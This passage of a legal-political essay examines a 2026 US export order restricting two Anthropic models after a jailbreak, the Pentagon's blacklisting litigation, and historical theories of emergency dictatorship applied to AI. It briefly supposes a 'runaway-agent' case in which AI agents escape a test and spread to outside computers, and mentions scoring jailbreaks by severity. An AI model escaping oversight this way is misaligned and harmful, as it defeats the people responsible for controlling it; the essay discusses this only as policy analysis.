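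Rozenshtein thought the authority was at least plausible on its face, but that it depended on what exactly the government was controlling. The government has the strongest case for controlling the weights, which are the technology itself. But the weights of a model like Fable never leave the company's servers, so this would affect only foreign employees with direct access to them, perhaps including people the company needed to fix the flaw. The government could also try to control dangerous answers. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. He was most doubtful about treating all remote use as an export. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet, and in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them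 to remote access. A bill passed by one chamber is weak evidence of what existing law means, but it suggests that many legislators saw a gap.

The Harvard Law Review essay develops the last point. The rule on foreign nationals inside the United States applies only if someone "releases" technology or source code to them. In 2016 the Bureau explained that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. A person who uses Fable sees its answers but never its weights or code. Commerce could reply that a rival can send a model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the rules exempt ordinary compiled software from this kind of control, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The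 essay finds no reason why the possibility of laborious copying should count for more with an AI model.

The essay's argument is more convincing than Rozenshtein's, partly because he published on 15 June, the day before the letter became public, and had to guess at its contents. The letter named the two models and did not mention particular outputs, which weakens the theory that Commerce was controlling dangerous answers. Based on the published text, the order was probably sound for employees who handled the weights and doubtful for nearly everyone else it cut off.

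No court has settled whether the order was lawful. Anthropic complied and negotiated, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued. The startup, which builds litigation software on Anthropic's models, filed its case in Washington on 23 June, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). It asked the judge to strike down the order, and The Next Web (2026) reported that it had signalled it would seek an injunction. It argued that the order went beyond what either the Export Control Reform Act or IEEPA allows, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban* (2026). Anthropic did not join the case. When asked about it, the company pointed to an earlier statement thanking the administration for working to resolve the matter quickly, according to Traders Union's *Legion LegalTech challenges U.S.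 order that cut Anthropic model access*.

Commerce lifted the order a week after Legion sued, and there has been no public report of a ruling since. Courts usually dismiss a challenge to an order that no longer exists. Legion could answer that a defendant should not escape judgment by stopping voluntarily while it remains free to start again. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls, which would help that argument.

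### The Pentagon's earlier blacklisting of Anthropic

Some observers suspected the June order was a punishment, because the government had already tried to punish Anthropic once that year. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

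On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to lift its restrictions on Claude. If it refused, he said, he would designate the company a "supply chain risk" and shut it out of government work. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats the company as a danger to the military and the other treats it as indispensable.

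Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March under two procurement laws, so Anthropic had to bring two cases. It has won one and so far lost the other.

In the California case, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. She also found that it had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand and had shown no urgency that would excuse this. The Pentagon's whole rationale was in a four-page memo written after Trump and Hegseth had announced their bans. The official who wrote it warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during military operations, but the company cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it. On 4 March,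 the day after the formal designation, the same official emailed Anthropic's chief executive about their contract talks, writing "I think we are very close here". Lin concluded that the government had wanted to make a public example of a critic.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the parallel designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* traces the difference from Lin's ruling to the wording of the laws. The law before Lin concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law before the D.C. Circuit covers manipulation by "any person", so the Pentagon did not have to show hostile intent. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply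 Chain Risk* (2026). The majority also found no retaliation. It accepted that the Pentagon had skipped the notice the law requires, but called the error harmless.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think the law lets the government blacklist a contractor for enforcing its restrictions honestly and openly, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Her objection seems strong, because on the majority's reading almost any supplier that builds limits into its product could count as a risk. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s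 Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. For now the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its own contracts, but Lin's injunction still blocks the wider ban.

None of this proves that the June order was a reprisal. Hegseth did celebrate it in public, and Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. But a different department issued the order, acted after a report from one of Anthropic's own investors, and lifted the order within three weeks. The White House also pressed OpenAI to hold back a model, though by request. More generally, a legislature gives an official with a grudge much more room when it words a law's trigger to cover "any person" than when it requires proof of an adversary, because a judge can ask whether there is an adversary.

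### How the order answers the four design questions

The June order was quick, and Anthropic obeyed it within hours. The table compares the order's safeguards with those of the Pentagon designation, which is a low standard.

| Safeguard | June export order | Pentagon designation |
|---|---|---|
| Published reasons | None from the government, though the press printed the letter after four days | A four-page memo, which Anthropic saw only after it had sued |
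| Expiry date | None reported | None, since the exclusion was permanent |
| Role for Congress | None | Notice to committees, but no vote |
| Route to court | No special route; a customer sued after 11 days | A petition to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days, and an ordinary lawsuit |

Trump did not have to declare a national emergency because Commerce used an ordinary regulatory power. The National Emergencies Act therefore did not apply. That Act has its faults, but it at least requires a president to announce what he is doing and renew the emergency every year. An official who can get the same result under an ordinary statute avoids even those modest duties.

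The standard for government action was equally loose. Commerce had to decide that the models posed a risk, but neither the regulations nor the letter specified how serious a jailbreak had to be. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four measures: how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone can turn them into a weapon, and how easy they are to find. A scale like this would give officials a test that outsiders could check. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak would have scored low on the first measure, which is a good reason not to let the companies write the scale by themselves.

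Commerce restricted only two models, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. But it restricted access by nationality, which the company could not check, so a rule about foreigners cut off all users of the two models, including Americans and the defenders who were using Mythos to secure their systems. A power written for AI could have restricted only the dangerous function, or exempted vetted users from the first day instead of the fifteenth.

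Commerce alone decided when the restriction would end. Because the restriction had no expiry date, Anthropic had to bargain to get it lifted, and Commerce never had to justify extending it. That probably helps explain why the company promised so much.

The risk of teaching attackers how to repeat the jailbreak justified withholding the method, but not the legal basis for the order, the level of danger or the conditions for getting the model back. A judge could have seen the technical evidence in private. These safeguards would not have delayed the order. Commerce could have sent the same letter at 5:21 p.m. on the same Friday, with an expiry date and a duty to publish reasons the following week.

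Anthropic said in its statement of 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts. Rozenshtein notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power days earlier, along with protection against political favouritism. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set the standards and the procedure.

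Court review would need a deadline of its own. The procurement law behind the Pentagon's designation lets companies go directly to the D.C. Circuit, and Anthropic did so on 9 March, within days of receiving notice (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). The judges refused a temporary halt on 8 April, after 30 days, which is longer than the whole June order lasted. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during a war (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*). They did agree to speed up the case, and heard argument on 19 May, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Even so, judgment did not come until 200 days after the petition.

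## Can a constitution create a temporary dictator and then return to normal?

The Commerce Department's June order had no expiry date, and the department itself decided when to lift it. The Roman Republic set tighter limits on its dictators. For about three centuries, Rome responded to crises by giving one man near-absolute power, and as far as the surviving accounts show, each dictator gave it back. Later writers based the idea of constitutional dictatorship on this practice, using "dictator" to mean the holder of a lawful, temporary office.

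The American founders knew about the Roman dictatorship but created no such office in the Constitution. In *The Federalist*, a series of essays defending the new Constitution, Alexander Hamilton recalled how often Rome had to "take refuge in the absolute power of a single man". *The Imbecilic Executive* (Prakash, 2013) remarks that many people must find this one of the most troubling examples of a vigorous executive.

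### How Rome appointed a dictator

Two consuls, elected for a year, normally led Rome, and each could block the other. This made tyranny harder but could paralyse the city when an enemy army was close. Appointing a dictator took several steps:

1. The Senate, a council made up largely of former officials, usually found that there was an emergency and asked for a dictator. It often suggested a name.
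2. One of the consuls chose the dictator in a ritual at night. He did not need his colleague's consent.
3. The consul gave the dictator a stated task. This was usually a war, but some dictators only held elections while the consuls were away, and a few only hammered a nail into a temple wall to ward off plague.
4. The dictator asked an assembly of citizens to confirm his authority.
5. He resigned when he had finished the task.

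A dictator could do almost anything within his task, but he could not take on other business unless the Senate told him to. A man appointed to hold elections, for example, could not decide to lead an army. A dictator also needed the Senate's permission to spend public money. The consuls stayed in office under his command. The tribunes, who protected ordinary citizens, probably kept their power to veto official acts, but the ancient sources disagree about this and about whether a court could try a dictator after he resigned.

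The evidence is mixed for the usual textbook claim that a dictator served for six months at most. Some dictators seem to have stayed longer, and the Roman historian Livy describes one who objected to a six-month limit as a break with tradition. If there was no firm limit, Rome relied mainly on the custom that a dictator left once his task was over. That would make the office hard to copy, because a legislature cannot enact a custom the way it can enact a time limit.

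In Livy's best-known story of a dictator, Cincinnatus left his farm in 458 BC to rescue a trapped army, won, and resigned on the sixteenth day. Historians put little faith in such early stories because the Romans began writing their history only after military dictatorships had passed out of living memory. The record of Roman dictators always giving up power may therefore be partly legend.

Lazar (2013) argues in *Why Rome Didn't Bark in the Night* that the Romans used the dictatorship cautiously but accepted it as a legitimate part of a flexible system of government. She contrasts them with Americans, who use emergency powers often but remain suspicious of them.

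### Sulla, Caesar and Machiavelli's defence

Rome stopped appointing dictators after 202 BC. Its wars had moved overseas and often lasted for years, so a short command no longer suited them, and the Senate extended the terms of ordinary generals instead. The dictatorship had proved unsuitable for long emergencies more than a century before anyone abused it.

Sulla, a general who had just won a civil war, revived the title of dictator in 82 BC. A new law gave him the office for as long as he liked, with the task of writing laws and putting the republic in order. It also approved what he had already done, including the killing of his political enemies. Although he eventually resigned, the office had lost its most important limits. A consul no longer freely chose the dictator, and only Sulla could decide when the republic was in order.

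Julius Caesar held his first dictatorship, in 49 BC, for eleven days. He then took the office for about a year, later for ten years, and in early 44 BC for life. A group of senators murdered him within weeks, and Rome abolished the dictatorship.

In his *Discourses* on Livy, published in 1531, the Florentine political writer Niccolò Machiavelli argued that Rome lost its freedom because it let generals keep their commands too long. He did not blame the office of dictator for Caesar, because he reasoned that a man with an army can always get a title, but not the other way around.

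He also thought that in a crisis, a republic without such an office would have to either follow its ordinary procedures and perhaps fall, or break them and set a precedent. Once citizens have seen officials break the law for good reasons, they find it harder to stop others who falsely claim to have good reasons. He also admired the rule that the consuls chose the dictator. They had the most to lose from having a superior, and he thought they would resent one less if they had chosen him themselves. The Senate, consuls and tribunes all stayed in place and kept watch on the dictator.

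### Schmitt's two kinds of dictator

The contrast between Cincinnatus and Sulla resembles a distinction drawn by Carl Schmitt, a German legal theorist who later joined the Nazi Party. He developed it in a book of 1921. Schmitt (1926), in *Dictatorship*, an encyclopedia entry with the same title as the book, gives a short version:

- A **commissarial dictator** takes office under an existing constitution and uses exceptional powers to protect it.
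- A **sovereign dictator** rules after the old legal order has gone and uses unlimited power to create a new one.

Schmitt's usual example of sovereign dictatorship is a national assembly that meets after a revolution, such as the one that governed Germany in 1919 until it enacted a new constitution. A revolutionary party can also claim to rule provisionally on behalf of the people's true will. Schmitt notes that such a party itself decides when the people are ready to govern themselves.

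A dictator is commissarial, however harsh or powerful he is, if he owes his position to a constitution that still exists and to which the country is supposed to return. But nobody can be sure in advance that the dictator they appoint will be of this kind. A president may take office lawfully, claim to be protecting the constitution, and use his emergency powers to replace it. Schmitt's *Political Theology* (1922), discussed in the next section, went much further in doubting that law can control an emergency.

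### Rossiter's eleven criteria

In *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), published after two world wars and the Depression, the American political scientist Clinton Rossiter tried to write rules that would keep a dictatorship commissarial. He thought it an "inescapable truth" that no government can survive if it rules out dictatorship when the nation's life is at stake. He argued that democratic constitutions suit peaceful conditions, and that in a great crisis a government needs more power, held by fewer people, with fewer legal limits. He reached this view by studying ancient Rome and the crisis governments of Germany, France, Britain and the United States.

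He did not think the arrangement was safe. The most obvious danger, he wrote, was that a constitutional dictatorship would become permanent and unconstitutional. *Book Reviews and Notices*, a review of the book, counts eleven rules for preventing this. In paraphrase they are:

- **At the start:** a government should resort to dictatorship only if it is indispensable for preserving the state and its constitution. The people who will hold the power should not decide whether to begin. The government must arrange for the dictatorship to end before it starts.
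- **During it:** every measure needs a legal basis. The government should restrict rights and change procedures no more than the crisis requires, and should make no permanent changes. The people in charge should represent every group that wants to defend the constitution. Someone must answer afterwards for each action.
- **At the end:** the people who hold the power should not decide when to give it up. The dictatorship must not outlast the crisis, and the country should then return as fully as possible to its earlier form of government.

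Some of these rules are much easier to enforce than others. A law can give one body the power to declare an emergency and another the power to act, and it can set a date on which everything lapses. But someone has to judge, under pressure, whether a measure is indispensable and whether it goes further than the crisis requires. In practice that is usually the government, which has the strongest reason to judge its own measures leniently.

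### How Article 48 failed

Germany's 1919 Weimar Constitution gave the president an emergency power much like the one Rossiter had in mind. If public safety and order were seriously disturbed or endangered, Article 48 let him take whatever measures he thought necessary and use the army to help carry them out. He could suspend seven basic rights, including personal liberty, free speech and property. He had to inform the Reichstag, the elected parliament, immediately, and revoke any measure if a majority there voted to demand it.

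The constitution also called for a law to settle the details and limits of these powers, but parliament never passed it. Schmitt pointed out in 1926 that this left the president with more freedom than emergency laws normally allowed, and that some people already regarded the president's decrees as a second way of making law, alongside parliament.

Friedrich Ebert, the republic's first president, used Article 48 on 136 occasions, generally with the agreement of the government and parliament. In the autumn of 1923 he used it against hyperinflation and revolts from left and right, and the republic survived. But even in these years officials used the article for things that had little to do with saving the republic. A decree of January 1924 abolished trial by jury to save money and replaced juries with mixed panels of professional and lay judges, which Germany still has.

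The breakdown began in July 1930. Chancellor Heinrich Brüning could not get his financial plans through the Reichstag, so President Paul von Hindenburg enacted them by decree under Article 48. On 18 July the Reichstag used its power to revoke the decree, by 236 votes to 221. Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag the same day under a different article and issued a new version of the decree before the elections, while there was no parliament to object.

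The Reichstag's right to revoke decrees now did little to restrain the government. The September elections had raised the number of Nazi seats from 12 to 107. The Social Democrats had voted to revoke the July decree, but they mostly tolerated Brüning's later ones, partly because they feared that another election would help the Nazis further. Decrees quickly replaced ordinary laws.

| Year | Days the Reichstag sat | Laws it passed | Decrees under Article 48 |
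|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 94 | 98 | 5 |
| 1931 | 41 | 34 | 44 |
| 1932 | 13 | 5 | 60 |

Adolf Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933. After a fire at the Reichstag building on 27 February, he persuaded Hindenburg to sign a decree under Article 48 that suspended basic rights nationwide. The police used it to arrest the Nazis' opponents, above all the Communists. On 23 March the Reichstag passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws on its own. The fire decree remained in force until the end of Nazi rule.

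By Rossiter's criteria, Article 48 was badly designed. The president both decided that there was an emergency and held the emergency powers, and no measure had an expiry date. The abolition of juries broke the rule against permanent changes. Parliament's right to revoke measures met the requirement that someone else be able to end the emergency, but the president could prevent this by dissolving parliament. This is only a weak test of the criteria, since Rossiter had studied Weimar before he wrote them.

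France's constitution of 1958 corrected one of these faults. The president cannot dissolve the National Assembly while using his emergency powers under Article 16. But he can decide when to stop using them. Charles de Gaulle invoked the article in April 1961 against a revolt by generals in Algeria. The revolt collapsed within days, but he kept the powers until the end of September. A 2008 reform allows members of parliament to ask the Constitutional Council, once the powers have been in use for 30 days, for a public opinion on whether the conditions for using Article 16 still exist.

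### Would Germany have been safer without it?

*Crisis Government*, an encyclopedia article, warns that emergency provisions can tempt ambitious parties and may eventually serve a "pseudolegal revolution". Hitler's use of the fire decree closely fits this description. It also counts against Machiavelli's claim that titles matter little to a man who already has force behind him, because a judge or police officer who would have hesitated to obey a usurper could follow a decree the president had signed under the constitution.

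A defender of constitutional dictatorship would point to 1923. Without Article 48, the republic might have fallen a decade earlier, or its leaders might have broken the constitution to save it, though nobody can know. But this is a better argument for some kind of emergency power than for Article 48, which lacked limits that would hardly have hindered Ebert.

*Resisting Democratic Backsliding* argues that constitutional rules can help to stop a democracy from breaking down, although it says Weimar's collapse led many scholars of comparative politics to conclude that such rules can do little. The paper draws on reports that three German émigré scholars, Franz Neumann, Herbert Marcuse and Otto Kirchheimer, wrote during and just after the Second World War. They thought a constitution is stable when political parties represent a country's main social and economic divisions and compete without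 trying to overthrow its economic system. On this account, constitutional design can help to create that kind of competition.

The sceptics are probably right that no right of revocation could have saved the republic after the election of July 1932, when the Nazis and Communists, who wanted to destroy it, together held a majority of seats. They are probably wrong about July 1930, when the Nazis were still a tiny party. A rule against dissolving parliament in an emergency would have let its vote stand and forced Brüning to bargain for a budget, although he might well have failed.

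Emergencies also seldom have the clear beginning and end that the Roman model assumes. Scheppele (2023) observes in *States of Emergency as a Script for Undermining Constitutional Government* that governments in a crisis usually alter the normal rules rather than suspend the law, especially if the threat persists. If she is right, there may be no single moment when a country returns to normal, because the normal rules themselves have changed.

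### The American version

Sanford Levinson and Jack Balkin, two American law professors, think the United States already has constitutional dictators and has failed to limit them properly. In *Constitutional Dictatorship* (2010), they use the term for a system that lets a person or institution make binding rules and apply them "unhindered by timely legal checks". An official who eventually has to answer to a court can still be a dictator in this sense if the court rules too late to matter.

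They contrast this system with Rome's, which limited a dictator's time and did not let the person who held the power declare the emergency. In the United States, the president usually announces a crisis and asks Congress for new powers. Congress grants them and seldom takes them back, so later presidents can use them in other crises, sometimes of a completely different kind. The law gives the president so much discretion that he does not need to claim to be above it. The statutes that might apply to AI fit this pattern well. For example, a president who wanted to close a data centre in 2026 would find a power over radio stations that Congress granted in 1934.

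Levinson and Balkin also describe "distributed dictatorships", in which several officials each hold largely unchecked power over one subject. Their examples are the Federal Reserve (the US central bank) during the financial crisis and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which can impose quarantines. They had tried out the idea on their blog during the crisis. Levinson (2008), in *Who's your constitutional dictator?*, proposed Henry Paulson, the Treasury secretary. Balkin, writing as JB (2008), noted that President Bush's staff, who usually insisted on the president's personal authority, made no such claim about the money supply, and wrote that Bush was content with "the dictatorship of the Fed".

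"Dictatorship" is a strong word for a central bank's lending, and Congress can change the Federal Reserve's powers whenever it has the votes. Rossiter himself admitted that "constitutional dictatorship" was a "rag-bag phrase". But the definition does capture what was unusual about the June order, which Commerce imposed and lifted before any court had decided whether it was lawful. Commerce therefore held a very small dictatorship in Levinson and Balkin's sense, even though nobody had declared an emergency.

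Levinson and Balkin later disagreed during Trump's first presidency. According to *A Republic If We Can Keep It*, a review of their exchanges from that period, Levinson thought the country was already entering a constitutional dictatorship under Trump, while Balkin did not think it had reached a constitutional crisis.

In 2010, their central proposal was that lawmakers design the structure of emergency power in advance. Nobody can foresee every crisis, but Congress can decide beforehand who may declare an emergency and how long it may last. In *Reconsidering the Modern Hanoverian King*, Levinson (2013) suggests that the "czars" whom presidents appoint to run a policy area should need Senate confirmation and have to testify before Congress. He also wonders whether Congress should be able to override a veto with 55% of the vote, given that presidents win about 95% of veto fights. That change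 would make it much easier to end an emergency against the president's wishes, but it would require a constitutional amendment.

### A dictator with one task

Most emergency laws give power to a president or prime minister, who already commands the army and the civil service. An AI emergency might not require command of either. Congress could instead give an agency head a single power, such as ordering cloud companies and network operators to disconnect particular machines and preserve their logs. An official with no other powers would find it much harder to use the emergency to take over the rest of the government.

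Levinson's case for experts supports relying on an independent agency head. He calls modern presidents "gifted amateurs" at best. He notes that Paulson and Ben Bernanke, the head of the Federal Reserve, made the key decisions in the financial crisis, while Bush hardly appears in one of the best-known books on the subject. Levinson finds that reassuring. A president is even less likely to be able to judge whether a log shows AI agents escaping from a test. An independent agency head could also act when the president did not want to. None of the existing American powers ensures that.

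Levinson concedes that experts often disagree and that a president still chooses which ones to listen to. The government and Anthropic, for example, disagreed about Amazon's jailbreak. Much of the relevant expertise is also inside the companies that the official would have to regulate.

A narrow task can also grow. In September 2020 the CDC used a 1944 law on the spread of disease to ban many evictions across the country, reasoning that evicted tenants would spread COVID-19. The Supreme Court blocked the ban in August 2021. An official managing an AI crisis might similarly start by disconnecting infected servers and end by deciding which companies could rent computing power. But Congress sometimes narrows a power after seeing how an agency used it. After the Federal Reserve rescued individual firms in 2008, a 2010 law limited its emergency lending to programmes open to many borrowers and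 required the Treasury secretary's approval.

Independence would be harder to secure. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not protect the sole director of a powerful consumer agency from being fired by the president. The same rule would probably apply to the single head of an AI agency. A president could threaten to fire the official unless the agency shut down a friend's rival or left a friend alone. Senate confirmation and public testimony would make such a threat more embarrassing but would not prevent it.

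The Roman division between declaring an emergency and acting on it would help with both problems. Congress could require a small panel of judges and technical specialists, on call at all hours, to confirm that the trigger had occurred. The panel would gain no power by confirming it, and the official could not act until it did. But in the runaway-agent case the panel would have to decide within a few hours from incomplete logs, so it would probably defer to the official at first. A second hearing a few days later, with the company present, would be a better check.

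Emergency powers are harder to end under American law than they were in Weimar, at least on paper. Since *INS v. Chadha*, Congress has lacked the Reichstag's power to revoke an emergency order by its own vote. An American statute would therefore need to state the task precisely and make the power expire automatically.

A return to normal is feasible in the runaway-agent case, where the task is to remove particular agents from outside computers. The power can end once investigators have found no activity from those agents for a set number of days. Because nobody can be certain of finding every copy, the law would also need a final date on which the power expires.

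In the dangerous-release case, the task is to restrict a named model until its developer fixes a stated flaw. The power can end when the model passes an agreed test, or after a few weeks if the government has not shown that the danger remains.

The **long-pause case** does not suit a temporary dictator. A dictator told to halt training "until AI is safe" would also decide when the task was finished, as Sulla did when he was charged with putting the republic in order. A legislature that has months to act can pass an ordinary law and decide for itself when the pause should end.

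## Does emergency power always escape the law?

A narrow task, an expiry date and a panel of judges restrain an emergency official only if the official complies with them. Carl Schmitt, who distinguished commissarial from sovereign dictators, came to think that no such limit could hold in a true emergency. If he was right, officials appointed under even a well-drafted AI emergency law could not be held to its limits.

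### Schmitt's argument

Schmitt, in *Political Theology* (1922), begins with the sentence "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." By an exception he meant a danger so grave that the state suspends its entire legal order to survive. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Legal rules work only in fairly normal conditions. No rule applies to chaos.
2. Nobody can foresee every emergency or list in advance what it will take to end one.
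3. The law can therefore say, at most, who should act. It cannot limit when that person acts or what he does.
4. Someone has to decide whether conditions are still normal, and whether to suspend the law if they are not.
5. Whoever decides this has the highest power in the state, and no law binds the decision. That person is the sovereign.

The argument depends mostly on step 3, which does not follow from step 2. A rule can limit the response to a danger that nobody foresaw. A ban on torture applies equally in a flood, a war or a cyberattack, and a rule that every emergency order lapses after 30 days requires no forecast. Schmitt would answer that the sovereign could suspend these rules too. But whether the sovereign could do so in practice depends on whether soldiers, officials and judges would obey, which has little to do with foresight.

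Schmitt conceded that time limits, lists of permitted measures and mutual checks would make the question of sovereignty less important, though he denied that they would eliminate it. He also wrote that not every emergency decree is an exception, because a true exception involves unlimited authority. This greatly narrows his claim, since most emergency powers do not suspend the law entirely. To extend the claim to those powers, he needed to show that limited powers always become unlimited, but the history of Article 48 in Weimar Germany shows only that they sometimes do.

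He took part of his case from Jean Bodin, a sixteenth-century French jurist. Bodin thought it absurd that a prince should have to consult a senate before suspending a law, because the prince would then rule at some times and the people at others. Most modern constitutions have roughly the arrangement Bodin rejected.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt* raises two further objections. A legal system can give someone the final say on each question, as it does with a supreme court, without putting anyone above the law. And in many Western democracies nobody seems able to suspend the law altogether, yet these countries plainly have legal systems. The article also describes how Schmitt, as a Nazi, defended Hitler's killing of political opponents without trial. Scholars still disagree about how far his earlier work led him there, but even his critics take seriously his question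 about who decides.

### Agamben and the permanent emergency

The Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben accepts much of Schmitt's description but draws a bleaker conclusion. Schmitt insisted that the exception still belonged to the legal order, because its purpose was to restore conditions in which law could work. In *State of Exception* (2005, first published in Italian in 2003), Agamben treats that connection as a fiction. He thinks a state of exception creates a space without law, in which officials' orders have the force of law without being laws.

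Agamben's model is the *iustitium*, a Roman measure whose name means a standstill of the law. He distinguishes it from the dictatorship, which was an office with a legal basis. When the Senate saw a grave threat, it could call on the consuls to do whatever was necessary, and the ordinary limits on officials stopped applying. A consul might then kill a citizen without the usual judgment by the people. According to Agamben, a consul who did this was neither carrying out the law nor breaking it.

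Agamben's main modern example is President George W. Bush's order of 13 November 2001 on foreign terrorism suspects. The men held at Guantánamo Bay were neither prisoners of war nor accused of a crime, so no body of law settled what the government owed them. The Supreme Court later restored some legal protection. In 2004 it let the detainees petition federal courts, and in 2008, after some had been held for more than six years, it ruled that the Constitution guaranteed them that right.

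Agamben thinks emergency has become an ordinary technique of government, often without any formal declaration. He takes this larger claim from Walter Benjamin, a German Jewish critic who wrote in 1940, the year he died while fleeing the Nazis, that for the oppressed the state of exception was the rule. If Benjamin was right, Schmitt's theory fails by its own standard, because an exception was supposed to bring back normal life.

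His best evidence comes from France. The country was under a state of siege from August 1914 until October 1919, almost a year after the fighting stopped. In 1924 the government obtained special powers to protect the currency, and in 1935 another government issued more than 500 decrees for the same purpose. The left, under Léon Blum, condemned the practice as "fascist", but once in office it asked for similar powers in 1937.

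This is good evidence that emergency methods spread from war to economic policy, and that parties which oppose them when out of power want them once in government. It is much weaker evidence for Agamben's claim that constitutional dictatorship "leads inevitably" to totalitarian rule. The French powers of 1924 had a four-month limit. Switzerland gave its government unlimited powers in August 1914 and remained a democracy.

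### Agamben on the pandemic

Agamben applied his theory to COVID-19 almost immediately, which damaged his reputation. In *The Invention of an Epidemic*, published on 26 February 2020, he called Italy's emergency measures "frenetic, irrational and entirely unfounded". He relied on a statement by Italy's National Research Council that the country had no epidemic and that 80–90% of cases were mild or moderate. By the end of March, Italy had recorded more than 12,000 deaths. The Polis Project's *Coronavirus, naked life and the importance of Giorgio Agamben*, which defends him, explains that he thought terrorism no longer worked as a reason for exceptional measures and that the virus had replaced it.

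The French philosopher Jean-Luc Nancy, an old friend of Agamben's, replied that Agamben had once advised him against a heart transplant, and that he would probably have died soon if he had listened. The Hannah Arendt Center's *When Philosophers Are Blinded by Theory* (2020) compared Agamben's talk of an "alleged epidemic" to Donald Trump's remarks at the time. Critical Legal Thinking's *Must Society be Defended from Agamben?* (2020) called Agamben's articles "troubling".

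Agamben stood by his position. Jewish Philosophy Place's *(Theoretical Hot Take) Agamben Jumps the Coronavirus Shark* (2020) quotes him asking what becomes of a society "that has no value other than survival" and saying that he worried about what would come afterwards as well as the present. In *Reflections on the pest* (2020), he added that only a tyranny can rest on the fear of losing one's life.

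His mistake about the virus exposes a weakness in the theory. Someone who expects every emergency to be a pretext has little reason to examine the evidence for a particular one. That habit would be just as dangerous with AI, where only some warnings will be exaggerated. His worry about the aftermath was more reasonable, though events only partly bore it out. Italy's state of emergency began in January 2020 and lasted more than two years, but it ended in March 2022.

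### Dyzenhaus on black holes and grey holes

The legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus, who wrote his doctorate on South African judges under apartheid, thinks law can govern emergencies. Dyzenhaus, in *The Constitution of Law* (2006), distinguishes rule *by* law from the rule *of* law. A government rules by law if it has a statute behind it. The rule of law also requires it to respect basic principles that protect people from arbitrary treatment. He describes two ways in which an emergency can destroy this protection:

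- A **black hole** is a situation with no legal control. A legislature can create one by barring the courts from reviewing what the executive does.
- A **grey hole** is a situation with the appearance of legal control but little of the substance. A detainee might get a hearing, for instance, but no real chance to contest the government's case.

He considers grey holes worse, because the government can do much as it pleases and still claim to be obeying the law.

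Dyzenhaus's examples show how judges help to create them. During the Second World War, a British regulation let a minister detain anyone he had "reasonable cause to believe" was of hostile origins or associations. In *Liversidge v. Anderson*, every judge in Britain's highest court except Lord Atkin held that the minister's own word was enough. South Africa's highest court followed the majority's reasoning in 1964, when it refused to order the police to give a detained lawyer, Albie Sachs, reading or writing materials. The court accepted that the law aimed to pressure detainees into talking. Dyzenhaus argues that this decision encouraged the security forces to think they could torture people with impunity.

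These cases are awkward for his view, and he admits that the judicial record in emergencies is "at worst dismal, at best ambiguous". He answers that Lord Atkin and a few South African judges found grounds in existing law to resist the government, so the other judges could have done the same. Their example shows that law can restrain a government in a crisis, but not that it usually will.

A British case from 2004 supports him better. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Britain began detaining foreign terrorism suspects without trial. Eight of nine judges in its highest court accepted that there was a public emergency, but eight of nine also held the detentions incompatible with human rights, partly because British suspects who posed a similar threat remained free. Parliament replaced the scheme the next year. The judges limited the government's response while accepting its claim that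 an emergency existed, which is the kind of limit that Schmitt's third step rules out.

The same reasoning could apply to AI. A court reviewing the Commerce Department's June order could have accepted that the jailbreak was dangerous and still asked why the restriction depended on nationality, when an American attacker could have used the same method.

Dyzenhaus was not writing about AI, but by his tests the June order was at least a grey hole. It had a statutory basis and a customer was able to sue, but Commerce published no reasons, and Congress had exempted most export decisions from the usual court review.

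Dyzenhaus also doubts that Clinton Rossiter's eleven criteria can limit a dictator who judges for himself what is necessary. Rossiter's greatest example, Abraham Lincoln, broke one of the criteria by appointing himself.

### Posner and Vermeule on politics as the real limit

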